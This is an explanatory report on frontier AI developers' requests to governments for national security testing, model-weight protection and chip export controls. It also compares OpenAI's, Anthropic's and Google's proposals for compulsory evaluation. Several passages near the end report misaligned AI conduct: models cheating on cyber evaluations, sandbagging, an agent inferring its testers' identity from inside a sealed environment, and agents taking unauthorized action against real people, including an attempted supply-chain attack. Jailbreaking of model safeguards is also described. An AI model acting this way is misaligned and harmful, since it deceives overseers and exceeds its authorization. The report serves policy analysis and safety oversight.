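# What frontier AI developers ask of governments on security testing, protection of model weights and chip export controls

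## What are the developers asking for, and why do the three requests go together?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. American developers have asked governments, mainly the US government, for three national security measures. They want the government to be able to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. They want help, and in some cases rules, to stop thieves from copying their models. Several also want limits on the sale of advanced computer chips to China, though they disagree widely about how tight those limits should be.

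Only a few companies develop frontier AI models. Early in 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the maker of Claude), told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could build models at or near the frontier. A 2026 think tank commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts "roughly five frontier labs". Any such list would include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google. Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also train large models. Nvidia's position is different because it designs the chips that most developers train on, and export limits determine which customers it may sell to.

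### Weights, compute, export controls and tests

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model online in January 2025, so people can download them and use R1 without DeepSeek's permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access, which lets them refuse a request or close an account. A thief who copied those weights could run the model as R1's users do, and nobody could switch it off.

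Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Legislators use it as a rough sign of how powerful a model is likely to be. Anthropic (2026) would apply its proposed rules to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, provided the company also earns or spends a great deal on AI. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) accepts 10²⁶ as a stopgap, with the warning that FLOP counts alone are a poor measure of risk. For a feel of the numbers, take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running flat out would reach 10²⁵ in a million seconds, or about twelve days, and 10²⁶ in nearly four months. (Real training runs take longer, since chips never run flat out.)

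Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad without government permission. The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May, sorted countries into three tiers. Anthropic (2025) pointed out in a letter to the White House that, under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order just under 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without review. Orders of that size did not count against the rule's caps. The rule also covered some model weights, so export controls can apply to more than physical goods.

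A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that Anthropic voluntarily let the US and British governments test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Capabilities and safeguards are separate things to measure. When Anthropic tested R1, it found no capabilities directly relevant to national security, yet the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, including ones with an openly malicious purpose. R1 was already public, so the result could not affect its release.

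Three US agencies come up repeatedly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, evaluates frontier models for national security risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department, writes and enforces export controls. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, has a leading role in the new-model review that the White House set up by executive order in June 2026.

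Companies already test their own models and guard their own servers, but each of the three requests calls for powers or knowledge they lack. Only a state can forbid a chip sale. For testing, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists resources that no private company can replicate: classified intelligence, secure computing environments, and expertise in defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can see that its model answers a question about a pathogen, but it may not know whether the answer would help a weapons program overcome a real obstacle, because the people who know that hold security clearances. Intelligence agencies also know more than the companies do about who is trying to break in and steal model weights.

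### How one request leads to another

The three requests can be made separately, and some companies do so. Anthropic's letter of March 6, 2025 makes the fullest case for taking them together, based mainly on the link between chips and the theft of model weights.

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips and produces a file of weights. The United States withholds advanced chips from China so that Chinese developers can do less training. A rival who steals the weights gets the result of training without needing the chips for it, and customs officers can't stop a copied file the way they can stop a shipment of chips. Anthropic concluded that the theft of a single frontier model could "significantly harm the entire export control regime", and that the controls themselves make American weights a more attractive target. The controls would keep some of their force after a theft, because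 the thief would still need chips to run the model, and a lot of them to run it for many users.

Testing is less closely tied to the other two requests. The letter presents it mostly as early warning that would let the government find out quickly what any powerful model, foreign or domestic, can do before somebody misuses it. The connection to the other requests has to be inferred, and it is that testing shows which models are worth guarding. The letter asks for export restrictions on "certain model weights", and somebody has to decide which. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would have each developer run a security program scaled to the harm that a breach would cause, and without a test there is little basis for estimating that harm.

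Security testing, in turn, depends on protecting the model's weights. A government tester may find that a model has a dangerous ability but that its safeguards work. That finding holds only while the developer controls the weights, because anyone else who gets them can try to remove the safeguards. This is why Anthropic's framework states that a model fit for release "is not safe if it can be stolen".

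Tests of foreign models can also show how large the American lead is, and so whether the chip limits are having any effect. OpenAI (2025) asked for such comparisons in its own reply to the White House. By June 2026 the company was calling leadership in computing power "a frontier safety strategy", but partly for a different reason from Anthropic's. OpenAI wants the United States to have enough computing capacity of its own to evaluate and govern frontier systems when security requires it, which denying chips to China would not by itself provide.

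### What the argument takes for granted

The case for joining the requests leans on three premises, all of them open to dispute.

One is that compute drives capability. Anthropic calls it "the most important ingredient" in building frontier models, and the usual support is the scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as developers put more computing power and data into training. OpenAI's version is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Written out, with R for resources and k for a constant:

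intelligence ≈ k × log₁₀ R

Each tenfold increase in resources adds k, so a rival with a tenth of the compute is always k behind, however large both sides grow. The formula can support either side of an argument about chips, because denying a rival nine tenths of its compute sets it back only one step, and how much that matters depends on what a step is worth. OpenAI says the value of each added step grows extremely fast. The same document also reports that the cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold every twelve months. If the cost of training fell at that pace (only a guess, since OpenAI's figure is for use), a rival with a tenth of the compute would arrive about a year late. On that reading, chip limits delay a rival but don't give a permanent advantage.

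Another premise is that a lead in AI has security value. In March 2025 Anthropic expected that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It described this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. If such systems are coming, it plausibly matters to armies and spies who has them first. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives a more concrete example. It reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious security flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. A state with sole use of such a model for a few months could repair its own systems or attack other people's. Amodei has had to reconcile this view with his earlier warnings about an AI race. He told ChinaTalk that he still fears a race, and that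 he worries about the case in which the United States and China are evenly matched.

The last premise is that rivals cannot reach the same capabilities by other means. They might make their own chips, smuggle American ones, get more out of the chips they have, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Supporters of the controls point to figures such as those from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, whose *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that only three of the 29 known models trained at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 by January 2025 were Chinese. These figures are evidence about scale, but the argument depends on capability. Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared the replies to the White House, quotes the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, as saying that the controls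 hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing, which could be read as a sign that the controls were failing or as a reason to tighten them.

Part of the case for these requests holds even if China can build frontier models on its own chips. Withholding American chips would then achieve less, and so would keeping Chinese spies away from American model weights. But the weights would still need protection from criminals, and the case for testing hardly depends on China, because a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen is dangerous whichever country leads in AI.

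Not every company supports all three requests in full. In its reply to the White House, Google (2025) asked for "balanced" export controls and complained that the Diffusion Rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, including Google itself. Microsoft, also a cloud provider, published a blog post against the rule, and Nvidia called it "misguided" on the day it came out. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers but move more countries into the top one. It was lukewarm about export controls on model weights, qualifying its mention of them with "if any". These positions match what each company sells, but that does not show that any of them is wrong.

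### How the companies ask

Much of the record for 2025 comes from replies to the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the government published on February 6 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anyone could submit one reply of up to 15 pages by March 15, on topics that included chips, security and export controls. Anthropic replied on March 6, OpenAI and Google on March 13, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported nonprofit that speaks for its member firms, on March 14. In April the White House (2025) published the comments, which numbered more than 10,000.

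The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on July 23, 2025. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the 28-page document recommended actions to federal agencies but did not bind them. Every reply had to state that the government could reuse its contents "without attribution", which makes influence hard to trace. A sentence in the plan that resembles a company's letter may come from that letter or from any of the thousands of others that made the same point.

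Companies also publish policy papers on their own initiative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each did so in June 2026, with more detailed proposals on testing than the year before. Chief executives write essays, which can go further than a corporate letter. In an essay dated June 10, 2026, Amodei wrote that the measures Anthropic and other safety advocates had been pressing for, including transparency laws and chip controls, "are not enough". Executives also testify before congressional committees, where the members choose the questions. Direct lobbying leaves the least public record. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders the same week OpenAI released its paper.

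The main requests, in order of date:

| Company | Date | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | January 2025 | No Diffusion Rule |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Looser chip rules than the Diffusion Rule, in a blog post that Jones quotes |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Federal capacity to test models, joint work on lab security, tighter chip controls |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Voluntary testing through one federal office, relief from state AI laws, a revised three-tier chip rule |
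| Google | March 2025 | "Balanced" chip controls, a better-funded BIS, one federal framework in place of state laws on frontier models |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Continued controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, more investment in CAISI |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | Compulsory CAISI evaluation with no power to block a release, security rules for weights, stronger chip controls |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Compulsory independent evaluation and security programs, government authority to block or deter dangerous releases |
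| Google | June 2026 | An industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, yearly audits, early government access to some models |

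## How does a government test a model for national security risks, and what did developers ask it to build?

In March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the White House for a federal office that could test frontier models. The government already had one, CAISI, which was then called the AI Safety Institute. It had tested models from both companies in 2024, together with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both companies wanted that work to continue, and Anthropic wanted the government to equip it much better.

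President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By October 2026, CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The steps of a test

A government needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has voluntary agreements with developers that let its staff examine models before and after public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing an open-weight model requires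 no consent because anyone can download the weights. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers.

Developers frequently give CAISI a version of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, since a tester who gets a refusal learns little about what the model can do. The outer safeguards may include classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The model itself is also trained to refuse some requests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers ran the American models with the outer safeguards off and the trained refusals in place. The scores are therefore closer to the minimum these models can do than the maximum, because someone who trained the refusals out of a stolen copy might get more from it.

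Testers then give the model tasks to carry out, and the public record is fullest on cyber tasks. The simplest are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to break into a deliberately weak program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has a suite of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). ExploitBench, a set of tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real attacks. Testers give the model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and score how far it gets between crashing the program and taking it over. A cyber range is larger still, a simulated network that the model must cross step by step from an initial point of access.

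In biology, testers can put questions to a model and grade the answers, but making a weapon takes much more than correct answers. A better measure is uplift, the difference between what people can do with the model and without it. Measuring it properly takes human volunteers, a comparison group and a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, so it is slow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the American guidance on how to do this, is still a draft. It opened for comment on November 24, with a deadline in February 2027. Tests of models for nuclear risks are mostly secret.

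A score means little without something to set it against. Human experts are one yardstick. After testing more than 30 models, AISI reported in December 2025 that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, as MLex (2025) summarized its findings. Older models are another, and here CAISI borrows from school examinations a technique called item response theory. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

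pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, then sets the scale so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. CAISI then plots scores against release dates to convert the gap in points into a lag in months.

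Testers assess safeguards separately, on the version of the model that the public uses. They try to jailbreak the model, which means wording or disguising a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The Star described four experts at AISI who asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon and turned to a custom algorithm when it declined. AISI reported in December 2025 that every model it had tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, though jailbreaking took its testers 40 times longer than it once had. That is real progress for the developers, but the delay may not deter a determined group that can spend a few days trying.

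After the tests, the testers tell the developer what they found. Under the agreements, any repair is voluntary. OpenAI says, for example, that its work with NIST uncovered two new flaws in its products. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Researchers then combined them with a known method of hijacking an AI agent, which could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate its user on other websites.

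### Why some of it has to be secret

According to NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and works with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on methods. A good test of weapons knowledge asks about the steps where people trying to build weapons get stuck, so the questions alone reveal which steps matter. The marking scheme is even more sensitive because it contains the answers. Neither can go through a company's ordinary servers, where its staff could read them. The model therefore has to run on computers cleared for secret material, and the people testing it need both security clearances and an understanding of AI.

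Microsoft wants governments involved for much the same reason as OpenAI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise these tests need as "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with.

### The requests of March 2025

Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute and build on the agreements that companies had signed with it. It wanted NIST to write national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and Homeland Security, in partnership with developers, and to draw up a protocol for running them systematically. It also wanted the government to have classified computing for this testing, both in the cloud and on its own premises, and to hire a team that combined national security knowledge with technical skill in AI.

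Anthropic's evidence came partly from its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before. The company reported what it called concerning improvements in the model's capacity to support parts of biological weapons development, which it had found in its own tests and confirmed in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. A company interested only in sales would be unlikely to disclose this, although the disclosure also advertises how capable the model is. Anthropic presented building testing capacity as a step to take before anyone decided whether tests should be compulsory.

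In its reply, OpenAI asked the government to build less, possibly just a reworked version of the institute. It offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state AI laws, an incentive that only Congress could fully deliver. Google also wanted federal rules in place of state ones. By contrast, all four of Anthropic's requests would have been useful even if every state law had stayed in force.

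The AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted much of what developers had asked for. It gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier systems for national security risks alongside their developers, called for CAISI and the security agencies to build and update the tests together, and told federal agencies to prioritize recruiting AI researchers. It also provided for evaluations of foreign systems, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* links CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek to that part of the plan. It is less clear whether the plan met the request for classified computing. The high-security data centers it recommended could serve testers, but they were meant for military and intelligence use more broadly.

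By then the institute had survived, but with a new name, CAISI, and narrower instructions. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical weapons. It also has to represent American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. When the U.S. Department of Commerce set out the new role, it said CAISI would work with BIS, the export control office.

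### From two agreements to five

The voluntary agreements began in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The American and British institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access and staff. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn and published the results in November, then did the same for OpenAI's o1 in December.

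President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, issued between the agreements and those reports, divided the work among agencies. Biden made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. He told the NSA to develop the means to run classified tests of models' cyber abilities. He assigned tests of nuclear and radiological risks to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear arsenal. In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic encouraged the new administration to keep using the memorandum.

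The nuclear work shows how a secret test can lead to a public safeguard. NNSA staff know which questions about nuclear technology are worrying and which a student might ask, but they can't share the classified reasons with a company. Anthropic and the agency instead developed a classifier to tell worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and in August 2025 Anthropic reported that it was 96% accurate in early trials. How much the other 4% matters depends on whether the errors are missed weapons questions or blocked questions from physics students.

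On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements remained in force in updated form. That brought the total to five developers, not including Meta. The new agreements allow tests in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Microsoft also signed an agreement with Britain's AISI that covers both national security and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

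Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. In June, the White House set up a separate review by executive order. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days. The team that Anthropic asked for needs people who could earn far more at the companies they test, and such turnover doesn't help recruit them. Funding was also tight from the start, with Congress allowing NIST up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 to set up the institute.

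### What the published tests found

CAISI's public reports are mostly about Chinese models, since its tests of American ones often involve unreleased products. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It included some private tests because a model's training data may contain the answers to public ones.

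The table gives some of the scores from CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Mythos Preview is Anthropic's.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building working attacks (share of milestones reached) | 21.4% | – | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive: capture-the-flag puzzles | 39.3% | 32% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
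| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7% | 43.8% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software (public test) | 75.3% | 73.6% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public test) | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The four models score nearly the same on the science questions, but the American models score almost twice as high as the others on the private programming test. Leaked answers could explain part of this difference between the tests, and so could the fact that the science questions have become too easy to separate strong models. Anyone who judged the American lead by the science scores in the bottom row would conclude that it had almost disappeared.

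GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 published jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack but include no stated malicious purpose. Testing only the malicious requests would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

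Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their results before its weights were due to be released. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

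The newest of these assessments, dated September 17, 2026, covers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past those of protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks.

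CAISI has reasons to judge foreign rivals in ways that please Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees it. When it reported on DeepSeek in September 2025, he announced that "American AI dominates", as NIST recorded. But its later findings don't all favor American models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests. Britain's AISI also provides an independent check. It estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber, down from six to ten months in 2025. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

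### What a test can miss

Scores depend on how much computing testers allow, because a model solves more problems when it works longer or makes more attempts. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes both the measured ability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. On the simulated network, testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but a state with a large budget would have no reason to stop there.

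Other errors make models look more dangerous than they are. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut to the hidden text gets credit for a break-in it never performed. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that the designers had built in. AISI and CAISI therefore limited their conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already access. CAISI's biology safeguard test grades whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. Scores are also noisy. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one July report and 24% in the other, a wider gap than the 0.9-point standard error suggests.

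A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten methods for detecting it. To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognize a test, and that may not be hard. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. The agent still worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. None of this proves that any frontier model has hidden an ability from a government, but the possibility makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

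Testing itself has become risky. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). It has since tightened the security of its test environment. In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices apply to organizations that evaluate models as well as those that train them, and include checking and strengthening containment before any agent resumes work.

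## Should testing be compulsory, and should a government be able to stop a release?

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal law that would make outside testing compulsory for the strongest models. Until then, both testing and acting on the results had been voluntary. If a test goes badly, OpenAI would leave the release decision with the developer, while Anthropic would give the government a way to block or deter the release.

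Supporters of compulsory testing usually argue that a company may lose customers if it holds a model back for a month of tests and a rival doesn't, so each company has a reason to test less than it would if everyone had to. In April 2026, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called this a collective action problem central to AI risk. It added that 80% of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slowed.

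### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, would have Congress first make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. The director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official, and the center would get classified computing and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Evaluation before public release would become compulsory only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity to do it. The blueprint gives no date for that and doesn't specify who would decide that CAISI was ready.

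CAISI would examine a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that remained with those safeguards in place. The duty would apply to "the most capable frontier models", with no numerical cutoff, and a later version of a model would need a new evaluation only if it crossed some threshold. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The law would set CAISI a deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

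The evaluation would come with other requirements. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company was following its own safety framework and the federal requirements. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine what pre-release tests can miss, such as powerful models used only inside a company. OpenAI particularly wants them to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Companies would also report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

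### Anthropic's plan

Eight days later, Anthropic released its framework alongside Amodei's essay, in which he compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

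Under Anthropic's plan, each developer would publish a safety framework, name the executive responsible for it, and certify every year that the company had complied. It would publish a system card, a public account of a model's tests and behavior, with each release that was materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones. Every six months it would also publish a report on the risks of all its models, including any much riskier ones in internal use. Outsiders should be able to follow most of the report's reasoning and come to a similar view of the risk. The developer would report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

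Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted reports and the company's most capable models. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk and whether the company's redactions were justified.

Anthropic recommends fines for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a framework or failing to report incidents, rising with repeated violations and scaled to global revenue. It is more tentative about the power to stop a model, which it presents as a set of "possible approaches". In the fullest version, a government agency could act when it found one of four violations:

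- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to limit the agency's power. Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, confine it to the four violations, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and let developers appeal quickly to a judge.

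Anthropic says policymakers could start with something lighter and revisit it later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a stronger position, that Amodei wants a federal agency able to block releases "from Day 1". *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), also from Axios, had called the ideas far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

### Three developers and the scope test

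Anthropic's rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from the size of the model and of its training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Take three imaginary companies:

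| Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | AI revenue | AI research spending | Under the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Birch | 200 billion | 12 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | $60 million | $400 million | No, too small a business |
| Cedar | 60 billion | 15 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | $900 million | $1.2 billion | No, too little compute |

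The financial test is meant to spare companies like Birch, which would come under the rules once its research budget passed $1 billion. Cedar is more worrying because it is a large business whose cheap model, if trained by distillation, might be as dangerous as Alder's, yet none of the duties would apply to it. Anthropic expects this problem. It says the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, that a capability threshold may then make sense, and that the agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

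A higher compute threshold would exempt more developers from testing. At 10²⁶, the figure that Google accepts as a stopgap, Alder would also be exempt. A capability threshold could cover all three companies, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. A short, inexpensive screening test could probably settle that, and only models that scored high would need the full evaluation.

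### One dangerous model under both plans

Suppose Alder's next model can guide an amateur through steps in making a biological weapon that used to require an expert, and simple jailbreaks get past its safeguards. Alder's testers know this, but a rival has just released a strong model, and Alder's managers want to go ahead with their release.

Under OpenAI's plan, Alder gives the model to CAISI, which finds the problem and recommends better safeguards. Alder can decline and release the model anyway, as long as it publishes the findings and its reply. That might breach a separate duty to "implement appropriate safeguards", but OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate" or specify the penalty. The ban on federal use wouldn't apply, because CAISI did evaluate the model. If someone later used the model to cause an outbreak, the victims might be able to sue. And if CAISI ran out of time, Alder could release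 the model with no findings to publish.

Under Anthropic's plan, Alder must test for biological risk and publish a summary. Its outside evaluator can read the full reports and try the model. If Alder or the evaluator concludes that the risk is significant despite the safeguards, the agency can fine Alder, hold up its other releases or, in an extreme case, make it restrict this model. Congress would decide whether the agency could act on its own authority or would have to ask a court.

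A weakness in Anthropic's plan is that the evaluator doesn't have to finish before release. The system card comes out with the model, and the wider risk report comes out every six months. The violation for dangerous models also concerns models "as deployed". Alder could therefore release the model before the agency could intervene, unless Alder already had an uncorrected violation or, perhaps, its staff had been using the model internally. Amodei clearly intends a check before release, so Congress would need to write that requirement into the law. An early check matters most for open-weight models, because the government can't recall them after release.

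### What the other companies want

Google's white paper, published on June 25, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) that industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check this once a year. These early audits would be procedural, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted technical standards. Google likens the FARO to bodies that write and enforce binding rules, yet Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary".

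Less than three weeks later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, went further than the company had. His personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body that would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores and update the benchmarks regularly. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, which amounts to a power to stop a release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running within months, ideally by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

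Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed the idea, as Fortune (2026) reported. So did Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies include SpaceXAI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). These endorsements shouldn't count for too much, because six weeks earlier Altman's company had ruled out giving CAISI the power to approve or block releases, which Hassabis's plan would lead to. Altman has also argued for an international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

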